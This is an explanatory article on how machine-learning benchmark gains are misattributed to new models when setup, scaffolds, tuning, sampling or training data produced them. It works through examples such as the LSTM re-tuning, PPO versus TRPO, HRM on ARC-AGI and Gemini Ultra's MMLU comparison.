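# Post hoc relabeling of model changes as capability gains in machine-learning reporting

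## What produces a benchmark score, and how a gain is credited to the wrong cause

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the results. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a system solves one when its change to the code makes the project's hidden tests pass. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Benchmark results have long influenced AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on an image-recognition benchmark called ImageNet. Today developers typically publish a new language model's scores beside those of an older model, and many readers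 take the difference as the amount by which the model has improved.

A benchmark score depends on the model and on how the testers ran it, and both can change between releases. Crediting the whole rise in a score to a better model is therefore often unsupported. Post hoc relabeling is the practice of doing this once the result is known. The resulting "relabeled gain" is a real increase in the score, but part of it came from something other than a better model.

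### What goes into a score

Strictly speaking, the model is the trained network, defined by its weights, the numerical values set in training. On its own, a language model only turns text into probabilities for the next piece of text. To test it, somebody has to write a prompt containing the question, choose how to draw words from those probabilities (the sampling), decide how many tries and how much computing to allow, and find the answer in the output. The setup is all of this, plus the hardware, the version of the tasks and the scoring.

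Even a multiple-choice test can be administered in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, looked at four public code libraries that administer GPQA-Diamond. Each words the instructions differently, and the default temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, is 0.0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. When Epoch tested the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test is short enough that chance alone could produce that spread, so prompt wording may no longer matter much on simple multiple-choice tests.

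It matters much more when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by running commands and reading what comes back. Another program, called a scaffold or harness, then gives the model its tools, manages its context (the text available to it at any moment) and decides when it stops. Claude Code and OpenHands are scaffolds. Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on agent scores that the tester controls. Tools can matter a great deal outside software work too. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* describes a re-run of MatSciBench, a materials-science benchmark, in which OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% when the testers took away its tools but left its weights unchanged.

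Other parts of the setup are harder to see from outside. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Testers usually run open models through a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short. With one host, the requested reasoning effort never reached the model, so three supposedly different settings gave the same performance. The code that reads and marks the answers can also affect the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that repairing faults in the evaluation process can move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

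### Two published numbers, four possible runs

Here, S(m, c) is the average score of model m over many runs in setup c, which includes the scorer. S is an average because the same model in the same setup rarely scores exactly the same twice. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation but gives the scorer its own letter.

An announced gain is a comparison with a baseline, the older model or method against which the gain is counted. In a typical launch the comparison is

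S(new model, new setup) − S(old model, old setup).

A score gain can reflect a change in the model, a change in the evaluation setup, or both. Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored 64 in a new setup, while the old model scored 40 in the old setup. The new model might also have scored 64 in the old setup, with the new setup helping neither model. Or the old model might have scored 64 in the new setup, with the new weights adding nothing. Or each change might have been useless by itself, and the 24-point gain required both. The two published scores are consistent with all three explanations, so they can't show which is correct.

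What would tell them apart is the two missing runs. Say the developer makes them, with these results:

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 52 |
| New model | 46 | 64 |

The two changes can be made one at a time, starting from 40. If the model changes first, the score rises to 46, so the model is credited with 6 points and the new setup with the remaining 18. If the setup changes first, the score rises to 52, so the setup is credited with 12 points and the new model then adds another 12. The model's share of the gain is therefore 6 or 12 points, depending only on the order. Each figure is also the result of a matched re-test, a new run in which the old and new models get the same setup and the same tuning effort (assuming the effort here was equal). Even with the larger figure, the model accounts for only half of the announced 24-point gain.

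The two counts disagree because of an interaction, the part of a gain that appears only when both changes come together. The new model alone adds 6 and the new setup alone adds 12, which would bring the score to 58. The actual score is 64. The extra 6 points belong to the pair:

64 − 46 − 52 + 40 = 6.

Interactions also complicate the usual remedy, ablation, which removes or swaps one component to see how much a result depends on it. The finished system scores 64. Restoring the old setup lowers that score by 18 points, and restoring the old model instead lowers it by 12. These drops add up to 30 points, although the total gain was only 24. Adding each change separately to the old system gives gains of 6 and 12 points, which add up to only 18. Neither total matches the gain because the effect of each change depends on whether the other is present. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling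 Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that too many papers propose a batch of tweaks without proper ablations, but they also called ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method and noted that it can require too much computing to be practical. A release that changes the model, the prompt, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget has 32 possible combinations of old and new, of which a launch table shows two.

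### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to remove the dependence on order. It gives each contributor its average added value over all the orders in which the contributors could join. In the example, the model gets the average of 6 and 12, which is 9, and the setup gets the average of 12 and 18, which is 15. The two shares now add up to 24. In effect, the rule splits the interaction equally, giving 3 points to each.

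Researchers already use this method on a related question, how much of the progress in AI came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) divides the improvement among three factors (algorithms, computing and data), which means averaging over six orders. It attributes between 25% and 70% of the improvement to algorithms, depending on which older and newer image classifiers are compared. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes 60 to 95% of the gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Both factors go into making the model, so the division is within m rather than between m and c, but the difficulty is the same. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes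 their effects hard to separate in the data.

A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), reports that the measured benefit of an innovation depends strongly on the amount of computing and on the reference point. By its extrapolation, two innovations whose value depends on scale could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, and a new balance between model size and training data. If that is right, much of the progress that earlier estimates attributed to a steady flow of better ideas came from ideas and computing together.

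There is an old argument that a number like 9 out of 24 should not be taken seriously at all. The geneticist Lewontin made it when writing about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 article. If two men lay bricks, he pointed out, each man's contribution can be measured by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He concluded that when causes interact, no quantities can be assigned to them separately.

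Lewontin's objection is hard to answer if the claim is to have found the model's true share of the gain. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing fairly, and no comparison of runs would show the 9 points it assigns to the model. A customer who keeps the old scaffold and buys only the new model will gain 6 points, and one who already has the new scaffold will gain 12. But the objection doesn't affect the four scores, which are facts about what happens under stated conditions and are more useful for most purposes than any division of the gain. It also doesn't justify the announcement, because crediting the model with all 24 points is a worse division than the Shapley value's.

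Lewontin also pointed out that shares of variation depend on what is in the sample, which matters for leaderboards, the public rankings of scores. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, submitted between 2023 and 2026, with a statistical model that splits each run's ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pair. Where the data allow a proper split, the model accounts for most of the variation. A single announced gain may still come mostly from the scaffold. The sample spans three years of fast progress and so contains very weak and very strong models, but two successive releases from one company may differ little while the scaffold changes completely. Bulut adds that none of the estimated effects is causal, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together.

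In the same data, 93 of the 111 models on the leaderboard appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. For such runs, the division of credit between model and scaffold depends mainly on the statistician's starting assumptions. The same problem arises outside coding. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) divides the success of research agents between model and agent design, but acknowledges that the division "is not uniquely determined" and compares eight candidate statistical models before choosing one.

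Where models and scaffolds do cross, Bulut can test whether the two contributions simply add up. Strictly they do not, though the departure is small on average. Individual cases can be large. An agent built by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%, when GPT-4o had reached 38 to 39% in two other scaffolds. (Bulut's pair term also takes in chance and unrecorded differences between runs, so not all of it is interaction in the strict sense.)

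Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case when they audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which requires an agent to fetch and clean trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold made every important decision, including when to retry, which duplicates to drop and when to submit. Kimi and Claude, two leading models from different companies, both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In the notation above, S(m, c) barely changed with m, so a high score was no evidence about any model. The scorer was also faulty, because it checked the form of the submission but not whether the records were correct. Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models with the old and new scaffolds and the old and new scorers. The models still tied when only the scorer was corrected. They separated into a clear ranking only when they made the decisions themselves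 and the scorer compared their records with the correct ones. With both changes, scores in the wider test of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

### When the change is in the training data

Training data does not fit neatly on either side of the table. Unlike a new prompt or scaffold, new training data changes the model's weights, so a matched re-test will correctly show any resulting change in score as an effect of the model, but the label "more capable" can still be wrong.

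The clearest case is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorized the answers will beat its predecessor in any setup, old or new, but the gain will vanish on questions that were not in its training data. A milder case is test-task training, or training on material similar to a benchmark without using its actual questions. What the model learns this way may be useful, but it may also be narrow.

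Unlike a gain from a scaffold, a gain from training data is known to belong to the model, so the remaining question is how far it extends beyond the benchmark. Answering it requires giving S a third argument, the test itself. If the 6-point gain in the old setup shrinks to 1 point on a fresh test of the same skill and equal difficulty, then about 5 of the 6 points were confined to the original benchmark. Running more setups on the original test would not reveal this, and holding the setup fixed would not prevent it.

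### Three things "more capable" can mean

Part of the confusion is innocent, because people who call a new model more capable may mean different things, and at least three of those meanings are legitimate.

They may mean that it does better in a fixed setup. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an early public ranking, used one. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes its aim as evaluating any model under exactly the same conditions, down to the order of the questions. By this meaning, the invented model is better by 6 points or by 12, depending on which setup the testers chose. This comparison is limited because the same setup may suit some models better than others, as EPAM's agent did.

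People who say a new model is more capable may mean that it does better than the old one when each is tested in the best setup anyone has found for it. Finding that setup is called elicitation, and it matters most to people who want to know the most a model can do, including those who test for dangerous abilities. If the best score found is 52 for the old model and 64 for the new one, the gain is 12. But that figure depends on how much effort went into finding a good setup for each model. Engineers may have spent months fitting a setup to the new model and no time on the old one. If equal effort would have brought the old model to 58, the gain is 6. Since nobody can try every setup, the best score found is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

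Or they may mean that the product, model and scaffold together, is better than what the same customer got last year. In that sense the 24-point gain is valid, because someone who wants bugs fixed has no reason to care which component fixed them.

Epoch AI draws a similar line when it recommends a standardized scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of capability. It warns that fitting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages tuning to the test. The relabeling error is measuring in one of these senses and reporting in another, most often by measuring the product and describing the model. The system did gain 24 points, but the claim that "the new model is 24 points better" is false in both of the other senses.

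### Choosing the cause after the result

The label is post hoc because someone decides what the score measured only after seeing that it is higher. Psychologists call a closely related habit HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known." Kerr (1998) coined the term in *HARKing* to describe a researcher who forms a hypothesis to suit the results and presents it in the report as though it had come first.

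*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes researchers who try many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising, and it makes the same criticism of choosing the metric or dataset afterwards. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) hypothesizes that fierce competition in the field encourages such behaviour. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a widely used aid to training neural networks. The paper that introduced it attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", but didn't define that quantity precisely enough to test the explanation. Nobody disputed that batch normalization helped, but later work cast doubt on the reason given. By then, other papers were already repeating it as well known.

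The parallel with Kerr is not exact, and Rubin (2022) disputes Kerr's account in *The Costs of HARKing*, arguing that the twelve costs Kerr listed are misconceived, blamed on the wrong practice, short of evidence, or stated without accounting for the checks that peer review and open data provide. Rubin is partly right. An explanation can be true even if someone thought of it late, and if all four cells of the table are public, it doesn't matter when the developer decided to credit the model, because any reader can do the subtraction. But when only the scores of 40 and 64 exist, neither open data nor careful review can separate the model's effect from the setup's. Labeling the gain late does harm chiefly because the label takes the place of a run. A developer who had predicted beforehand that the new weights would add 20 points would have seen at once that the old model had to be run in the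 new setup too.

A relabeled gain can result from honest confusion or from selective reporting. Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt?* makes a similar distinction between building a hypothesis from the results, finding one in the literature afterwards, and not reporting a hypothesis that failed. Much relabeling is probably honest confusion. The developer changed several things over a year of work, never ran the old model in the new setup, and sincerely believes that the new model caused the gain. In selective reporting, the developer did make that run, got 46 or 52, and left it out. The announcement gives 40 and 64 in both cases, so a reader without further evidence has no grounds for assuming selective reporting.

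A developer can accurately report a gain for the whole system by naming both setups and presenting 64 as the score of the new model in the new scaffold. Readers can then see what the number covers. Where a scaffold makes the decisions that a benchmark is meant to test, Zhang and colleagues recommend either giving those decisions back to the model or accurately relabeling the score as system-level performance. But a journalist or a rival making a comparison chart may copy the number without the footnote about the scaffold, and the gain is then credited to the model even though the developer never claimed that.

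## Tuning credited to new methods, 2006 to 2021

Machine-learning researchers were arguing about misplaced credit well before language models had scaffolds, and the usual cause then was tuning. Tuning is the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not learn. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Others control regularization, the measures that keep a model from memorizing its training data. Someone who invents a method may spend months tuning it, then compare it with an older method at its default settings or with a number copied from an old paper. Tuning shapes the weights, so strictly speaking its effects belong to the model, but the gain is still relabeled if the inventor credits all of it to the new method.

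Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, suspected that this had happened widely with classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as good and bad credit risks. Hand chose ten data sets at random and compared the best published result on each with linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from 1936. The old method achieved 85% to 100% of the best known improvement over the trivial rule of putting every case in the most common class. The remaining differences were small enough that they could come from who ran the test, since inventors know best how to get good results from their own methods. The percentages make the old method look closer to the best than it was, since on one data set it achieved 91% of the improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Friedman (2006) replied in a *Comment* that overhyped methods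 can still be important progress. In a *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and disputed only how large they were in practice.

Three years later, a survey of search-engine research provided better evidence for the suspicion. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of published results on TREC, a family of shared test collections for document search. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but scores had hardly risen since 1998. Each paper had beaten its own baseline, and the baselines were often worse than the median system originally entered in TREC. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues on the same survey, adds that Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published on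 one collection since then. Scores on one web-search task did climb over the years, so the survey was able to detect progress.

The paper became famous, but Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still compared their results with cherry-picked baselines. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) again found no upward trend in results on a widely used collection. It then added five recent neural-network methods to a strong baseline, and one produced a significant gain.

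### Language models: the LSTM re-tuned

Surveys like these show that something is wrong with the baselines, but measuring how much of a particular gain came from tuning requires tuning the old method properly and running it again. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, did this for the language models of the time, which read text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997. Two newer designs had outperformed it: the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search.

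Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same limit on the number of weights and the same automatic tuner, Google Vizier, which proposes settings, sees the results and proposes better ones. It adjusted six or seven settings per design and ran until the results stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is still choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, models with about 24 million weights scored as follows:

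| | Earlier published result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Part of its 20-point improvement came from better regularization methods that had appeared since its published figure in 2014, and an LSTM using some of them had already reached 69.0. But the newer designs had also been getting credit for those methods. Melis and colleagues suggest that the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, though they could not rule out that their own setup favoured LSTMs. A separate team working at the same time got an LSTM of the same size down to 57.3, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

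The order was the same on Wikitext-2, a larger collection, where the LSTM scored 65.9, NAS 69.8 and the RHN 75.6. One LSTM scored 76.3 there with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That 10.4-point difference came from settings alone, and it is larger than the 9.7-point gap between the best and worst designs. On a third test, in which models predict text character by character, the LSTM and the RHN nearly tied. None of the models quite reached the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues had trained them for only about a tenth as long.

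### Reinforcement learning: what made PPO better than TRPO

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. An update that changes the agent's behaviour too much can ruin its performance, so an algorithm called TRPO (2015) explicitly limits each change. PPO (2017) replaced the limit with clipping, which needs less computation and removes the incentive to change the behaviour beyond a certain range. Agents trained with PPO earned higher rewards, and researchers widely credited clipping for the improvement.

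Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine other changes that the PPO paper had barely described or left out. The code rescaled the rewards, for example, started from differently chosen weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate as training went on. The TRPO baselines had none of this. Engstrom and colleagues first tested four of the changes in all 16 combinations, searching for the best learning rate each time, and found that three of the four were necessary for PPO's highest rewards. Then they ran both algorithms with and without the extras on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average:

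| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO without extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

The usual comparison had been between the first row and the last, which puts PPO ahead by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. On Humanoid, switching from TRPO to PPO gains 88 points without the extras but loses 224 with them, so whether PPO helps depends on the extras. By the Shapley value, which averages the effect of the switch over both orders, the algorithm accounts for 93 points of the lead on Walker2d, 73 on Hopper and minus 68 on Humanoid, and the extras account for the rest.

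Engstrom and colleagues' numbers don't quite support their further claim that, with the extras held fixed, the choice of algorithm did not seem to matter significantly. With the extras on, PPO leads TRPO by 242 points on Walker2d and trails it by 224 on Humanoid, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The comparison may also have favored TRPO, because they searched for its best combination of extras but used the standard set for PPO. PPO without clipping, also tested with a search over the extras, did about as well as ordinary PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d (2867 against 3292). Clipping may therefore help, but it was not the main reason for PPO's lead over TRPO.

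### Image recognition: a 2015 network with a 2021 recipe

ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, was for years the baseline for new architectures. The new architectures were trained with new recipes, but the ResNet-50 figure they were compared with often came from an old one. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed only the recipe. The original recipe gave 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and the version in the popular PyTorch library gave 76.1%. Their best recipe gave 80.4%. It used a different optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), heavier distortion and blending of the training images, and 600 passes through the data instead of the original 90. A shorter recipe with 100 passes still reached 78.1%, so nearly half of the gain over the PyTorch version did not depend on much longer training.

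DeiT-S, a newer network of about the same size, had a published accuracy of 79.8%, apparently 3.7 points better than the PyTorch ResNet-50. Wightman and colleagues developed the best 300-pass recipe they could for each network and then swapped the recipes:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 by half a point when each network is trained with its own best recipe. When both are trained with the same recipe, the network it was made for wins, so identical settings alone do not make a matched re-test. But DeiT-S led with either recipe on a second set of test images, though by only 0.2 points with the one tuned for ResNet-50.

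The improved ResNet-50 beat the PyTorch version by 4.3 points on ImageNet. When Wightman and colleagues trained it further on five other image collections, its lead shrank to between zero and 0.7 points. Some of those tests left little room for improvement, since the older version already scored about 98% on two of them, but the results did not show a general gain in vision of 4.3 points.

### How an ablation works

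All three re-tests rely on ablation, and whether an ablation can be trusted depends on how it is done. Suppose a new system adds several parts to a baseline. In a leave-one-out ablation, the researcher removes one part from the finished system, trains and tests it again, then puts the part back and removes the next. The drop in score measures what a part contributes when all the others are present. In an add-one-in ablation, the researcher adds each part alone to the baseline, which measures what the part contributes without the others.

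The drops measured by removing one part at a time may not add up to the full gain, because parts may overlap or depend on one another. Two forms of regularization, for example, may both prevent the same memorization. Removing either one then barely lowers performance because the other still prevents it, so a leave-one-out test makes both look nearly useless. This may have happened in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a study of software that maps land use from images. The full system beat the bare network by 0.0925 on a measure of how well predicted areas match real ones, but the four leave-one-out drops added up to only 0.0284. The study attributes the difference to overlap, but it ran each version only once and never removed exactly those four parts together, so some of the missing gain may have come from elsewhere.

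When parts depend on each other, the drops from removing each one separately can add up to more than the drop from removing them all, as in the invented example of the 24-point gain. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a training method for mathematical reasoning in which the separate drops total 18.5 points, while removing everything lowers the score by 6.7. The paper presents this as a strength, arguing that the parts reinforce each other.

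*Rainbow* (2017) combined six published improvements to DQN, an Atari-playing agent, into a new agent called Rainbow, raising the median score from 79% of human performance to 223%. It then removed the improvements one at a time. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) also added each improvement to DQN separately, using smaller games and 100 runs per version on the simplest ones. One improvement, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average, sometimes made DQN worse when added alone, though the full combination was still the best choice overall. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) described a successor whose score fell most when its larger image-processing network was removed. Adding only that network to Rainbow gave a score of 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the complete successor.

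The thorough solution is to run every combination, as Engstrom and colleagues did with four of their extras. Where that takes too much computing, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a practical guide, suggests a fractional factorial design, which runs a planned subset of the combinations and can still estimate the main effects and selected interactions. Computing time is a serious obstacle, as Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that the original Rainbow results took about 34,200 GPU hours, before any tuning.

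The researcher also has to retune after each change. The old settings suited the complete system, so a version with a part missing may do badly only because its learning rate is now wrong. Wightman and colleagues found that they could not sensibly ablate their optimizer alone, because several other settings had to change with it. For a fair comparison, every version, including the baseline, should get the same number of tuning trials over comparable ranges. The researcher should choose the best settings on validation data and take the final score from separate test data. Equal tuning budgets can still be unfair to a method with many settings, which needs more trials to find good ones. Melis and colleagues wanted papers to report when a method works well only in a narrow range of settings, and they proposed separate "leagues" with fixed computing budgets.

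Finally, each version needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe and 100 seeds, and accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. Reporting only the best run would add about a quarter of a point over the average without any change to the method. Some ablation results in the same paper are smaller than that. One form of regularization appears to add 0.06 points, but this was measured with a single seed, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.10. Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that confirming every such choice statistically would have been unrealistic. For the language models, Melis and colleagues estimated the noise at about 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank and treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

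### Whether the cause matters if the gain is real

Lipton and Steinhardt complained about missing ablations a year after the LSTM re-test and used the re-test as a leading example. They put part of the blame on peer reviewers, who reward technical novelty. An author whose gain came from careful tuning or cleaner data therefore has a reason to emphasize a new architecture. Bundling several ideas also makes authors look as though they did more work, even though they skipped the experiments that would have shown which idea mattered. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. For example, a paper that reports one simple idea that works and two that failed deserves more credit than a paper that bundles all three for the same total gain.

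Which change deserves the credit may matter little to an engineer. Rainbow plays Atari games far better than DQN, whichever of its six parts is responsible, and a ResNet-50 at 80.4% is more accurate than one at 76.1%. The paper behind the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough proposed several techniques without ablations, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that the field was perhaps better off not waiting for the ablations.

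That reply is enough for someone deciding whether to use an existing system, but much weaker for someone deciding what to build next. A researcher who trusted the published perplexities in 2017 would have abandoned the LSTM, and one who believed the usual account of PPO would have worked on better clipping when rescaling the rewards mattered more. A company already using ResNet-50 could have gained about four points on ImageNet by retraining it, without changing the architecture. And as the search-engine surveys showed, gains over weak baselines may not carry over to strong ones.

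### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The same pattern recurred in 2025, with a much larger audience. In June, Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with only 27 million weights that pairs a slow "planner" module with a fast "worker". Its reported score was 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Posts about the model drew millions of views.

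ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the system in August on private puzzles, and the system scored 32%. ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small network. It considered the drop from 41% somewhat large but within normal variation, because the two sets of puzzles are not matched for difficulty. It then ran the ablations described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

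Replacing HRM's two-module design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, with no other changes, gave a score within about 5 points of HRM's. If anything, the comparison favoured HRM, which used more computing, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. HRM's repeated revision of its own answer mattered more, though it was advertised much less. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points over allowing none, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. When tested with a single pass, a network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

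The training material mattered too. Sapient had trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples, but not the answers, from the 400 public puzzles used to test it. When ARC Prize trained it on only the examples from those 400, it still scored 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from learning the specific puzzles in the test rather than general skill learned from others. Because ARC Prize changed one component at a time, the 5, 13 and 10 points are not shares of the 41%, but the architecture, which was the headline claim, had the smallest effect of the three.

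Results from a successor soon supported that reading. ARC Prize reported later in 2025 that the Tiny Recursive Model, which built on HRM and kept the repeated revision, had reached 45% with only 7 million weights. That score also depended partly on the setup. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that taking a majority vote over 1,000 samples added 10.75 points to the network's single-pass score. Like HRM, the network also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when the label was blanked out or replaced by a random one.

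## Prompts, repeated sampling and special versions in launch scores, 2023 to 2025

Since at least 2023, companies had been launching commercial models with scores obtained through elaborate prompts, large computing budgets, special versions of the models, and majority votes like the one that raised the Tiny Recursive Model's score. Applying a better training recipe to an older model takes a new training run. But anyone with access to the older model can give it a better prompt or take a majority vote over its answers, so this kind of relabeled gain is easy to check. Rivals and outside testers ran some of these checks in four disputes between December 2023 and April 2025.

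### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a family of models of which Ultra was the largest. Google's headline result was Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, whose creators put expert performance at 89.8%. On its Gemini web page, Google set Ultra's score beside 86.4% for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-4.

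OpenAI and Google had tested their models on the exam in different ways. OpenAI had used a five-shot prompt, which gives the model five solved examples before the real question, and had asked each question once. Google had Ultra answer each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", each time. If enough of the 32 attempts agreed on an answer, Google used that answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model gave directly, without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

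Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), contains the two runs that the web page left out:

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| 32 answers with reasoning | 87.29% | 90.04% |

The advertised lead of 3.6 points compares Ultra with 32 answers to GPT-4 with five examples. Which model was better at MMLU in December 2023 depended on the testing method. GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models get five examples, and Ultra leads by about 2.8 when both give 32 answers. The Shapley value averages these two effects of switching models, which nearly cancel, so it attributes about 0.03 points of the advertised lead to the model and the rest to the testing method.

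Sampling 32 answers appears to raise Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9. Part of that difference comes from GPT-4's baseline of 86.4%, which was OpenAI's own figure. When Google ran GPT-4 itself and took a single direct answer, GPT-4 scored 84.2%, compared with 84.0% for Ultra. Measured from those scores, the sampling method adds 3.1 points for GPT-4 and 6.0 for Ultra.

Some arithmetic explains how voting can raise a score at all. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five attempts is right when at least three of them are. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6%. The chance of four is 25.9% and of five 7.8%, which makes 68.3% in all. With 65 attempts the figure would be about 95%. But on a question where the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just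 31.7% of the time. An exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question would come out at 50% with or without the vote. Voting exaggerates whatever the model already tends to answer, so it raises the total only if the model leans the right way more often than the wrong way. (Where there are many possible wrong answers, the right one needs only to be the most common, which makes voting more useful.)

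This may be why voting alone, which takes the most common of the 32 answers, raised Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%. The other five points came from the rule of ignoring the vote when the attempts disagreed, and without that rule Ultra would have stayed below the human figure.

Google disclosed all of this. The report gave all four scores, the web page carried a footnote about "different prompting techniques", and Pichai and Hassabis credited a "new benchmark approach" with significant improvements. But the page used a rival's published figures wherever they existed, so its chart omitted the 87.29% that Google had measured for GPT-4. Comparison tables in 2026 still used rivals' published figures in this way.

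The report made a similar comparison on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It put Ultra more than 5 points ahead of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, by comparing Ultra's score from a majority vote over 32 answers per question (62.4%) with GPT-4V's score from a single answer (56.8%). With single answers on both sides, the lead is 2.6 points, and Ultra wins in four of the six subject groups instead of five. Pichai and Hassabis were more careful in the public announcement, where they quoted the single-answer score of 59.4%.

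Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, replied within a week without a new model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) describes running GPT-4 with Medprompt, a prompting method that the company's researchers had developed for medical exams and that combines several calls to the model into one answer. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls and 89.56% with 20. It reached 90.10% after the researchers added some simpler prompts and a rule for weighing all the answers by the model's confidence in them. The work took a couple of days.

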